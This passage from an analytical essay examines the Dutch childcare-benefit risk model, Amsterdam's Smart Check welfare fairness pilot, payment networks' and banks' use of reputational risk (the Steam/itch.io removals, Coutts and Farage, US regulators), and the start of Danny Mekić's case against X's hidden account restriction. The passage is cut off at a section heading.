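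In 2013 the benefits office introduced a "risk classification model". *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how the office used nationality, gives the fullest account. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and day-care center. It then added up the points for each indicator to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. The 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently in each monthly run, went to an employee for manual review. The employee could not see which indicators had raised the score. A review could delay payment, and the parent usually had to send in documents.

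One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Non-citizens received a higher score, though the director of the benefits office said that nationality alone was never enough to produce a high score. On the scorecard for May 2018, the nationality field was worth either 8 points or −1. The office had a legal reason to check nationality, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But citizenship is a poor proxy for lawful residence. The indicator raised the score of a French mother registered in Utrecht, who could qualify, just as it did for someone with no right to stay. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that an indicator based on registration and residence permits would have been more accurate, and concluded that the office had discriminated by nationality without justification.

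Officials also used nationality outside the model. In early 2014 they learned that 120 to 150 tax returns, nearly all with false deductions for charitable gifts, had come from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They then pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefit. Their analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that a shared neighborhood was the more likely explanation. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, they pulled the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants and marked 246 of them as risky.

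### How a missing signature became fraud

Most of the damage came from what officials did after selecting a family. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a 2020 parliamentary investigation, reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right.

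Parents whom officials had labeled as fraudsters automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked their intent. The label barred them from repaying in installments. Applying the €3,000 threshold meant judging parents' honesty, but the parliamentary committee found that the tax authority used it solely to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

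These rules hit poor families hardest even without data on identity. The state reimburses up to 96% of childcare costs for the lowest incomes and 33.3% for the highest. If two families each spend €12,000 a year on childcare and forget the same signature, the poor family must repay about €11,500 and the rich one about €4,000. Families lost jobs and homes, and some parents divorced. The committee titled its report *Unprecedented Injustice*.

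The algorithm was only part of the scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother who in 2012 received a demand to repay her allowance going back to 2008. The risk model did not exist until 2013. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 9,000 by July 2020, when the office stopped using it. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. If that monthly figure is typical, most of them came under suspicion in some other way, such as through an investigation of their childcare agency. Amnesty International does not argue that the model caused all the harm.

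The exact number of victims was still unknown in 2021. The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and by that June it had paid 19,000 of them. The compensation scheme also covered about 70,000 children. Amnesty objected that the flat sum did not compensate parents for the discrimination itself. The procedure was so complex that some parents faced a wait of years. In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, told parliament that the government accepted the authority's conclusions.

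### Proxy and presumption

Citizenship was plainly a proxy. The evidence suggests that officials also made a moral presumption about claimants, though this is harder to establish. Under the €3,000 rule, they presumed bad faith in anyone with a large enough debt, Dutch or not. The rule is also an example of widening, because a category meant for people who cheat the fund came to include people who forgot to sign a form.

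Separate evidence points to a presumption about particular groups. According to Amnesty International, civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and selected them by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, so the citizenship indicator would not have raised their scores, and doubts about lawful residence cannot explain why officials selected them. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes the tax authority's blacklist. An audit found that the blacklist focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", and being on it raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit.

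The two main investigations disagree about what to call this. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the office intended to distinguish people by race or could have foreseen doing so. Amnesty calls the model racial profiling because it considers nationality part of ethnicity. For the model alone, the narrower finding seems safer, since the model ignored second nationalities and treated all foreigners alike. The blacklist and the remarks about Caribbean families support Amnesty's broader charge against the officials.

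The fraud was real, and there is little sign that the campaign against it was a cover for some other aim. In 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, which the benefits director conceded in 2019 was wrong or incomplete. That statement concealed how the tax authority looked for fraud, which is serious but different from inventing the fraud.

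Dutch welfare offices were suspicious of how claimants lived before they used any of these models. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from MIT Technology Review, describes the case of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three. In 1984 she learned that a neighbor who worked for the welfare office had secretly recorded visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits, and she won them back in court. Rotterdam later used a model that ranked welfare recipients by factors such as their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes trace how norms about race and gender entered Dutch welfare practice, and argue that comparing the model's categories with that history could have revealed its biases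 before the city used it. Scoring people on their clothing is close to judging their values, because it penalizes a way of life that breaks no condition of the benefit.

### How selective investigation feeds itself

Unlike Gmail's filter, which learns from complaints, a fraud model learns from past investigations, and investigators find errors only where they look. Suppose groups A and B each submit 10,000 applications a year, and 10% of each group's applications contain errors. The agency can check 1,000. Because of some early suspicion, it checks 600 from B and 400 from A, and finds 60 errors in B and 40 in A. If its model counts every unchecked application as correct, the error rates appear to be 0.6% for B and 0.4% for A. The agency therefore moves another 100 checks to B each year.

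| Year | Checks on A | Checks on B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B | How risky B looks compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 80 | 4 times |

Neither group has changed. A more cautious agency that divided its checks in proportion to past findings would keep the split at 600 and 400 forever and never discover its mistake.

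The hit rate reveals the loop, because one check in ten finds an error in both groups. A model trained only on checked applications would learn equal error rates for the two groups and avoid the loop, provided that investigators judge both groups alike. If they overlook a missing signature in A but record it as an error in B, the hit rates will differ too. Having people check a random sample of applications from both groups, without knowing which group each application came from, would correct both problems.

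It is unclear how far this happened at the tax authority. The conditions for it existed, since the model learned from applications that staff had already classified, and the system approved low-scoring applications automatically. But a runaway loop should have strengthened the citizenship indicator with each round of training. Instead, retraining in 2018 showed that citizenship no longer helped predict errors, and the office dropped the indicator that October. The tax authority said this was because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes.

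### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more of the applications with real problems. More than half of its investigations turned up nothing wrong, even though investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the model, one employee would check each application the model flagged, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

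The journalism organization Lighthouse Reports examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave them its code and ran their tests on real applicants' data, which privacy law barred it from sharing. Smart Check used fifteen features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The designers chose a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

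The weak point was the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

When the city tested the model on recent applications in 2022, without consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this bias. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers' errors too, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

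### Four definitions of fairness

Whether a model is biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse calculated four for Smart Check's original version.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
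| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of these measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. On the fourth, Dutch applicants were worse off because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. This is because the base rate was higher among non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of their applications deserved investigation according to the city's labels, compared with 47% of those from Dutch applicants.

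When base rates differ, no imperfect model that is better than chance can equalize all four measures. A better model can still shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the general rule when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. In Amsterdam, however, that is what happened.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, the percentage of each group that is wrongly flagged. This is a reasonable aim and spreads needless investigations evenly across groups, but it does not protect innocent applicants equally. If a model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, then at these base rates it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. These false-positive rates measure the chance of being investigated for nothing, which an honest applicant would probably care about most. But they also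 depend on labels that may reflect caseworkers' suspicions.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. It gave less weight to cases worth investigating if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign applicants' features and a need for investigation. In tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the gap between their false discovery rates widened, as did the gap between the rates at which the model wrongly flagged full-time parents and people without children.

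### The live pilot and what it proved

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people for investigation than before, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

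In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another twelve months of testing.

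Amsterdam's pilot is good evidence that a model can pass a bias test on old applications and still be unfair to new applicants. It is much weaker evidence that a fair model is impossible, because the city tried only one correction, for one characteristic, on labels it knew were subjective. The pilot probably led to too many investigations because the threshold was too low, which is easy to fix.

The pilot was also small. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 146 wrong flags among women and 120 among men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. This result is not enough to show a stable bias against women or to rule one out. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

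### Whether to score claimants at all

Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if the pilot had gone well. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to discontinue the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. He also warned that reweighting for one characteristic could leave hard-to-detect bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

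These objections are serious, and they apply to people as well as to models. A caseworker who flags an application is also generalizing from past cases, and nobody can inspect a caseworker's reasoning the way they can inspect a model's weights. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that, by the city's own measurements, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls this a decision in its own right. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. Her reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle how the city should choose whom to check.

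Random selection would treat every group alike, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations will catch about 30 frauds and put about 970 other people through the ordeal of an investigation. Checking everybody is worse. Amsterdam did this until 2007, visiting the home of every applicant. A compromise would be to choose most cases by risk assessment and a small number at random. The random cases would show the true error rates and whether the selection was treating people fairly.

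The harm from a wrong selection matters at least as much as how often it happens. In the childcare affair, a proportionate response to a missing signature would have been to ask for it. Under that rule, even a biased model would have caused delay and annoyance instead of helping to ruin people. The strongest argument for Smart Check is that its flags led only to further checks by people. But a city spokesperson said that the national welfare system obliges municipalities to punish, which limits how lenient they can be.

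Safeguards may not persuade the people being scored to accept AI decisions. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, being offered a right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in these decisions only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected them. Amnesty thinks governments should keep AI out of such decisions altogether, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow profiling under strictly defined conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

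### The rules since the affair

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by a machine. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held in 2020 that this article did not cover the childcare model, because an employee reviewed every application the model selected. That employee could not see the reasons for the score, so the review was a weak safeguard against the model's bias. In April 2024 the government asked for advice on how the article applies to automated selection of tax returns and benefit claims, and the authority gave it that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

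Enforcement since the affair has been uneven. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the authority as saying that "very little has changed" in how agencies use such systems. In November 2024 the authority found that the student finance agency had broken the law by using an algorithm to detect abuse of grants for students living away from home. One of the algorithm's risk criteria was a student's type of education, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory* (2024).

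The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for registering high-risk systems with the European Commission. Registration helps outsiders only if the entries are accurate. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But the entry still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do, though the pilot confirmed neither claim.

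## Payment companies, banks and the category of reputational risk

Card companies and banks screen for fraud, as the Dutch tax authority did. They also turn away some lawful customers because of what banks call *reputational risk*, the danger that public disapproval of a customer will harm the bank. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. In 2023 the private bank Coutts told the British politician Nigel Farage that it was closing his accounts, after a committee had discussed his public statements. US bank regulators have since dropped reputational risk from their supervision. People made the contested decisions in all these cases, and software at most carried them out.

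### How a card payment works and who bears a loss

When someone buys a game online by card, the store sends the card details to a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor passes the request to an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the store's behalf. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, then routes the request to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment within seconds, and the money later moves back along the chain, minus fees. The store usually has no direct dealings with the network, so the acquiring bank and the processor pass on the network's rules.

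A buyer who disputes a payment can ask the issuing bank to reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The acquiring bank returns the money and recovers it from the store. The store usually bears the loss from stolen cards in online sales too, but if it has gone bankrupt or vanished, the acquiring bank bears the loss. Suppose a store takes $300,000 in advance orders and the acquiring bank keeps 0.5% of each sale, earning $1,500. If the store closes without delivering anything and buyers dispute half of the $300,000, the acquiring bank owes $150,000.

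Acquiring banks therefore have a good system-health reason to monitor the sellers they serve. Mastercard's *SPME Manual* (2020) requires monitoring of payment requests and deposits, and sets additional requirements for high-risk sellers that keep billing customers until they cancel. Software has to do most of this monitoring because there are so many payments.

### From losses to brand damage

An acquiring bank can count chargebacks and divide them by sales. Whether a sale is legal is harder to assess, since laws differ between countries, but a court can settle it. Mastercard's *Anti-Piracy Policy* bars illegal transactions and also any that Mastercard deems "in its sole discretion" to damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand, which neither a chargeback count nor a court can settle. A store could break this rule without having any chargebacks. According to Spilled's *Valve reveals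 payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*, the relevant rule, 5.12.7, also covers "patently offensive" content.

Mastercard has an ordinary commercial interest in its brand, but a lawful sale damages the brand only if enough people disapprove of the sale. Whoever applies the brand rule must therefore predict whose disapproval will matter. Gmail's filter counts complaints from people who received the mail, whereas objections from people who have never used the store can trigger a brand rule.

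The rule also encourages companies further down the chain to be too strict. Mastercard's rulebook allows it to charge banks assessments, in effect fines, when they fail to comply. Suppose an acquiring bank earns $50 a year from a game and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the game will bring a $100,000 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the bank gains by dropping the game even though it is 99.9% sure that Mastercard would not object.

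### The removal of games from Steam and itch.io

The advocacy group Collective Shout campaigned against both stores over *No Mercy*, a game that depicts rape and incest and that itch.io had already banned in April 2025. On 11 July the group published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the group urged them to stop processing payments for platforms that host games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. *Itch.io is the latest marketplace to crack down on adult games* (Ha, 2025) quotes the group's argument that such games "fly in the face of efforts to address violence against women". Collective Shout openly demanded a value rule and did not present it as fraud prevention. The organizations that co-signed the letter did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether they had tried to verify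 the letter's accusations.

On 15 July, Valve banned "certain kinds of adult content" from Steam, its online game store. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that developers now had to meet the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. One of the games Valve removed had incest in its title.

On 23 July itch.io went much further and hid every game marked as adult from its search and browse pages. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the store explained why its response was broader than Steam's. Valve approves each page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which has more than two million product pages, and the store did not trust creators' tags enough for a targeted search. It also had little power to resist, because without PayPal it could not have paid many of its creators, including those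 who made nothing adult.

Itch.io restricted the pages' reach by hiding them, but buyers kept access to games they already owned. The store did not warn creators in advance and said that a warning would not have been realistic. A smaller group of pages received a "content notice", which meant staff had decided itch.io could no longer support their sale. The store also published a list of themes that card networks prohibit, but acknowledged that many items on it "can be argued either way".

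Checkpoint Gaming's *Itch.io delists all "adult" games to keep its payment processors happy* (2025) reports that thousands of games became unsearchable. It quotes a developer who tagged an old game as adult and complained of an immediate "search shadowban". If the account is accurate, the tag alone triggered the restriction, because the game itself had not changed. The campaign's letter objected to a few extreme themes, but the restriction covered the whole adult category, including lawful erotic games with no theme of abuse. Relying on the tag also penalized creators who labeled their work honestly and missed those who did not.

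Early reports that the July action had caught the award-winning game *Consume Me* were much cited but wrong. A correction in PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* quotes the store's founder, Leaf Corcoran, as saying that the game had been missing from search since 2018 because its page did not meet the minimum requirements for indexing.

### What the payment companies said

Mastercard's statement *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (1 August 2025) denies that the company had "evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game platforms. Mastercard said it allowed all lawful purchases and required merchants only to have controls against unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content.

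Valve answered the same day in a statement to GamingOnLinux, reported in *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said that Mastercard had communicated with the processors and their acquiring banks but not directly with Valve, though Valve had asked it to. Valve had told the processors that since 2018 it had tried to distribute any game it legally could. The processors rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

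Both statements could be true. If Mastercard left its brand rule vague and the processors guessed at its meaning, each company could honestly say that another had made the decision. But a rule that lets Mastercard bar lawful sales is hard to reconcile with its claim to allow all of them. In Mastercard's favor, the activities that its *Anti-Piracy Policy* goes on to prohibit are all unlawful. Mastercard's messages to the acquiring banks are not public, so it is unclear whether Mastercard asked for a crackdown or the banks overreacted.

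The evidence about Visa is weaker. Checkpoint Gaming names it among the companies that had scrutinized itch.io, but Valve cited only Mastercard's rule. In late July itch.io was awaiting decisions from Stripe and PayPal, and it had stopped taking payments through Stripe for adult content.

As far as the public record shows, people made every important choice here. Campaigners wrote the letter, processors rejected Valve's argument, and both stores decided to comply. The only clearly automated step was itch.io's bulk removal of tagged pages from search. Nobody appears to have given chargebacks or fraud as the reason, and the processors openly relied on the brand rule, so there is little sign of a pretext.

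### Nigel Farage's account at Coutts

Decisions about a single customer are sometimes better documented. In November 2022 a reputational risk committee at Coutts, a bank owned by NatWest, decided to end the bank's relationship with Nigel Farage, a former leader of the UK Independence Party and the Brexit Party. The bank told him in April 2023. Its letters gave no reasons because staff had mistakenly used the template for financial crime cases.

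NatWest at first insisted that the decision was purely commercial. Farage used a data request to obtain the internal papers and published them. The Irish Times' *NatWest admits to 'serious failings' over treatment of Nigel Farage* (2023) quotes passages calling him a "disingenuous grifter" and accusing him of "pandering to racists". Quartz reports that the chief executives of Coutts and NatWest both left. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, had admitted discussing Farage's affairs with a journalist.

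Travers Smith (2023), the law firm NatWest hired to review the case, found that the decision was lawful and "predominantly" commercial, because Farage's accounts cost much more to run than they earned. The committee also worried about being seen to serve him, given his statements on the environment, race, gender and migration, and about looking hypocritical, because those statements did not fit the bank's declared purpose. Travers Smith treated these concerns as supporting factors. It found no evidence that Farage's support for Brexit or his party ties played a part.

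City A.M.'s *Natwest* said this conclusion failed the "sniff test". It quotes the committee as finding that Farage's economic contribution was "now sufficient to retain on a commercial basis", and that continuing to bank him was not compatible with Coutts because of his views. City A.M. overstates the review, which did not say that the decision was solely financial. But the first quotation is hard to reconcile with the bank considering the account "commercially unviable". Travers Smith had already addressed part of this criticism by noting that much of the published material came from a paper written for the meeting, not from a record of the decision.

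The review relies heavily on Travers Smith's view that Coutts would, with high probability, have kept Farage if he had been profitable, a scenario the firm acknowledged the committee had never considered. The firm did not say what would have happened to an equally unprofitable customer with uncontroversial views. Its findings suggest that such a customer might not have come before the committee. Farage's case went there after press reports about his comments on the Black Lives Matter movement and his alleged Russian links, and profitability was "not a material factor" at that stage. Coutts probably reviewed him because of his views, though its final decision probably depended on his being unprofitable.

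His public life also affected the costs. Coutts classed him as a politically exposed person, a customer whom banks must monitor more closely because of the risk of corruption. Travers Smith thought that this classification was wrong by 2022 but that Coutts would reasonably have rated him high-risk anyway, at a similar cost. His political prominence would therefore have counted against him even in a decision based only on profit, though the content of his views would not necessarily have done so.

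Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later looked for similar cases and found no recent evidence that banks had closed accounts over personal views, according to Brunel University's *City watchdog finds no evidence for recent political 'debanking'*. The government had asked it to collect the banks' own reasons for closing accounts, which is a weak test for pretext. Coutts told Farage that it was closing his account as a "commercial exit" and might well have given the regulator the same reason.

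### What regulators found at nine American banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing bank regulators to investigate "debanking" and take steps to prevent it. Knight and Doerr (2025), in *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, define debanking as closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or involvement in a legal but politically disfavored industry.

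In preliminary findings that December, the OCC (2025) listed nine kinds of business that the nine largest national banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, including coal, Arctic drilling, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco and adult entertainment. One bank stated a value rule explicitly when it restricted industries for activities that, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Other restrictions were at least partly about system health. For example, banks often attributed their limits on digital assets to concerns about financial crime. The OCC counted any requirement for extra review or approval as a restriction, so the list does not show that the banks turned all these customers away.

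The final report, in October 2026, covers the period up to September 2025. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement, says that the review drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes several of the cases:

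| Bank | What the OCC reported |
|---|---|
| PNC | Declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after staff objected to its conservative owners; one employee called the owners' views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values" |
| Capital One | Declined to serve abortion rights groups, an education group whose political arm endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights group |
| JPMorgan Chase | Repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer; staff later removed references to its politics from internal records |
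| Bank of America | Tried to win back a private prison customer after Trump returned to office, though the underlying reputational risk had changed little |
| TD Bank | Raised concerns about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify |

The PNC remark is direct evidence that at least one employee judged the owners' values. The altered records at JPMorgan come closest to showing pretext, since staff have little reason to delete a customer's politics from a file if politics played no part. Capital One's refusals affected both political sides, which counts against a simple bias against conservatives. The Bank of America case suggests that "reputational risk" can depend on who is in power, though the bank's defenders could reply that reputations do change with elections. In all these cases the OCC describes choices by employees, not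 by scoring systems.

The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called the evidence "irrefutable". The evidence is strong for some individual cases, but the OCC acknowledged that it could not say how common they were, and not every case established that politics had caused the refusal. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) notes that experts see political motives in the report. The president has a personal stake in the issue. He sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it closed his accounts over politics, which the bank denies. JPMorgan said its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination. It also blamed years of regulatory scrutiny for making the industry too cautious, and the administration agrees on this point.

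### Taking reputational risk out of bank supervision

Regulators made reputational risk an official category in 1995, when the OCC listed it among nine risks for examiners to assess, alongside credit and liquidity risk. Examiners could then criticize a bank for its choice of customers, even if those customers were lawful and paid their debts.

The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, ended this with a joint rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) bars the agencies from criticizing a bank over reputational risk or pushing it to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views or lawful speech. It does not stop banks from refusing customers on their own initiative.

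The agencies' main evidence is a statistical finding by the OCC that its reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it had accounted for their ordinary financial ratings. Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when public confidence collapsed. The agencies replied that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which examiners may still assess. That reply is convincing for the 2023 failures, but the OCC's finding is less conclusive than it looks. Ratings that worked could still have appeared useless if examiners' warnings led banks to fix problems early. The finding also covers only bank failures, and a bank with a damaged reputation can lose customers without failing.

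The objection that reputational risk is subjective is stronger. The agencies admitted that they had never been able to explain clearly which customers posed such a risk, and that examiners' decisions had at times reflected personal views. One commenter on the rule warned of an "economic heckler's veto", in which a powerful customer or investor threatens a bank's reputation to make it drop another customer. Collective Shout's letter worked in a similar way, although the group's influence came from publicity rather than wealth.

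Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026 and took comments until 27 April. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026) reports that the agencies removed more references to reputation risk from their joint documents in June. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests this could test the limits of its authority.

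Some of these measures put pressure on banks. The OCC now considers a bank's record on debanking when it decides on licenses and rates the bank's service to its community, and it is considering further changes to how it regulates the largest banks. A bank that wants a license may therefore keep a customer it has good reason to distrust, just as banks once dropped customers to please examiners.

### Private choice and essential infrastructure

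Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, argues for letting companies choose their customers. A bank may not drop a customer because of race or religion, but it is neither a public utility nor part of the government, so the First Amendment does not bind it. The government also requires banks to guard against financial crime, and they cannot do that without turning some people away. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely*, calls the ability to refuse customers a basic tool of risk management.

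Some lawful trades are riskier than others. Payment companies often treat adult content as high-risk, partly because some buyers deny making a purchase when a partner sees the card statement. But a processor that worries about chargebacks can, without judging the content, charge a higher fee or hold back part of the store's takings until the period for disputes has passed. If a company refuses a store with few disputes and won't offer such terms at any price, its objection is probably not about losses.

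Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who had earlier warned Google about Gmail's filter, took the opposing view in letters of 26 March 2026 to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. According to Southwest Ledger's *FTC sends warning leers to CEOs of PayPal Stripe Visa Mastercard*, he wrote that "full participation in commerce and public life" requires access to the financial system. The events at itch.io support him on this point, because the store, which had more than two million pages, took only days to change what visitors could find in order to keep its payment processors.

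The argument for private choice is strongest for a single bank with many competitors. Farage could look elsewhere, and NatWest offered him an account at its high street bank, though he considered it unsuitable. The argument is much weaker for a card network, because a store that changes its processor or acquiring bank must still follow the network's rules. Itch.io was looking for processors more willing to handle adult content, but any that accepted Mastercard would still be subject to Rule 5.12.7. The new US rule on reputational risk does not affect Rule 5.12.7, because it restricts only the two agencies that adopted it.

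American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that Ferguson's letters told Visa and Mastercard to watch for debanking by their member banks and stop it. This remedy would give the networks more power, because they would judge other companies' reasons for refusing a customer while their own brand rules stayed vague. A more useful remedy would make the networks publish what those rules forbid. Before cutting off a store's payments, they would also have to give it the specific reason and a chance to respond.

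## Danny Mekić and the hidden restriction of an account on X

EU law already requires social networks to give reasons when they restrict a user. In October 2023, X, formerly Twitter, hid Danny Mekić's account from search for five days without telling him. Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and privacy activist, had shared a news story about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material, and an automated filter had flagged his post as possibly breaking X's rules against child abuse. X admitted the mistake in January 2024. Mekić took X to court and largely won two rulings that July and an appeal in April 2026.

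### What happened in October 2023

The proposed law would require online services to look for child sexual abuse material. Mekić thinks it would enable mass surveillance. On 11 October he quoted another critic, who warned that services would soon scan the chats of "hundreds of millions of people" to find a fairly small number of criminals. His post linked to a story by the Dutch broadcaster NOS about criticism of the plans and contained the word *kinderporno*, Dutch for child pornography. X's detection system restricted his account the same day.

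Mekić could still post, but his posts no longer appeared in search results or in the timelines of people who did not follow him. X also stopped suggesting his account when someone started typing its name. He had more than 20,000 followers, while X had about 64 million users in Europe, so the restriction hid him from nearly everyone who did not already know him.

Mekić learned of the restriction on 13 October from other users. He wrote to X that day, and on 15 October X sent a standard reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, decided it was wrong and lifted it, again without telling him. On 14 November X referred him to its privacy policy and, in a separate email, described its automated checks for posts linked to child sexual exploitation. X did not explain in either message what had happened to his account. Its lawyers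 did not name the post of 11 October until 12 January 2024, after he had gone to court.

Published accounts differ on which post led to the restriction. Leiden University (2025), where Mekić was a PhD candidate, connects it with his opinion piece in de Volkskrant. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes a post accusing the European Commission of spreading misleading information, which was the theme of that piece. But the opinion piece is dated 13 October, and the Amsterdam district court found that X had imposed the restriction two days earlier because of the post containing the word *kinderporno* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The difference matters because Mekić accused the Commission of a disinformation campaign and illegal advertising in the opinion piece, so a restriction straight after it would have looked like retaliation. The earlier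 post mostly passed on the news.

### Why the filter caught a critic

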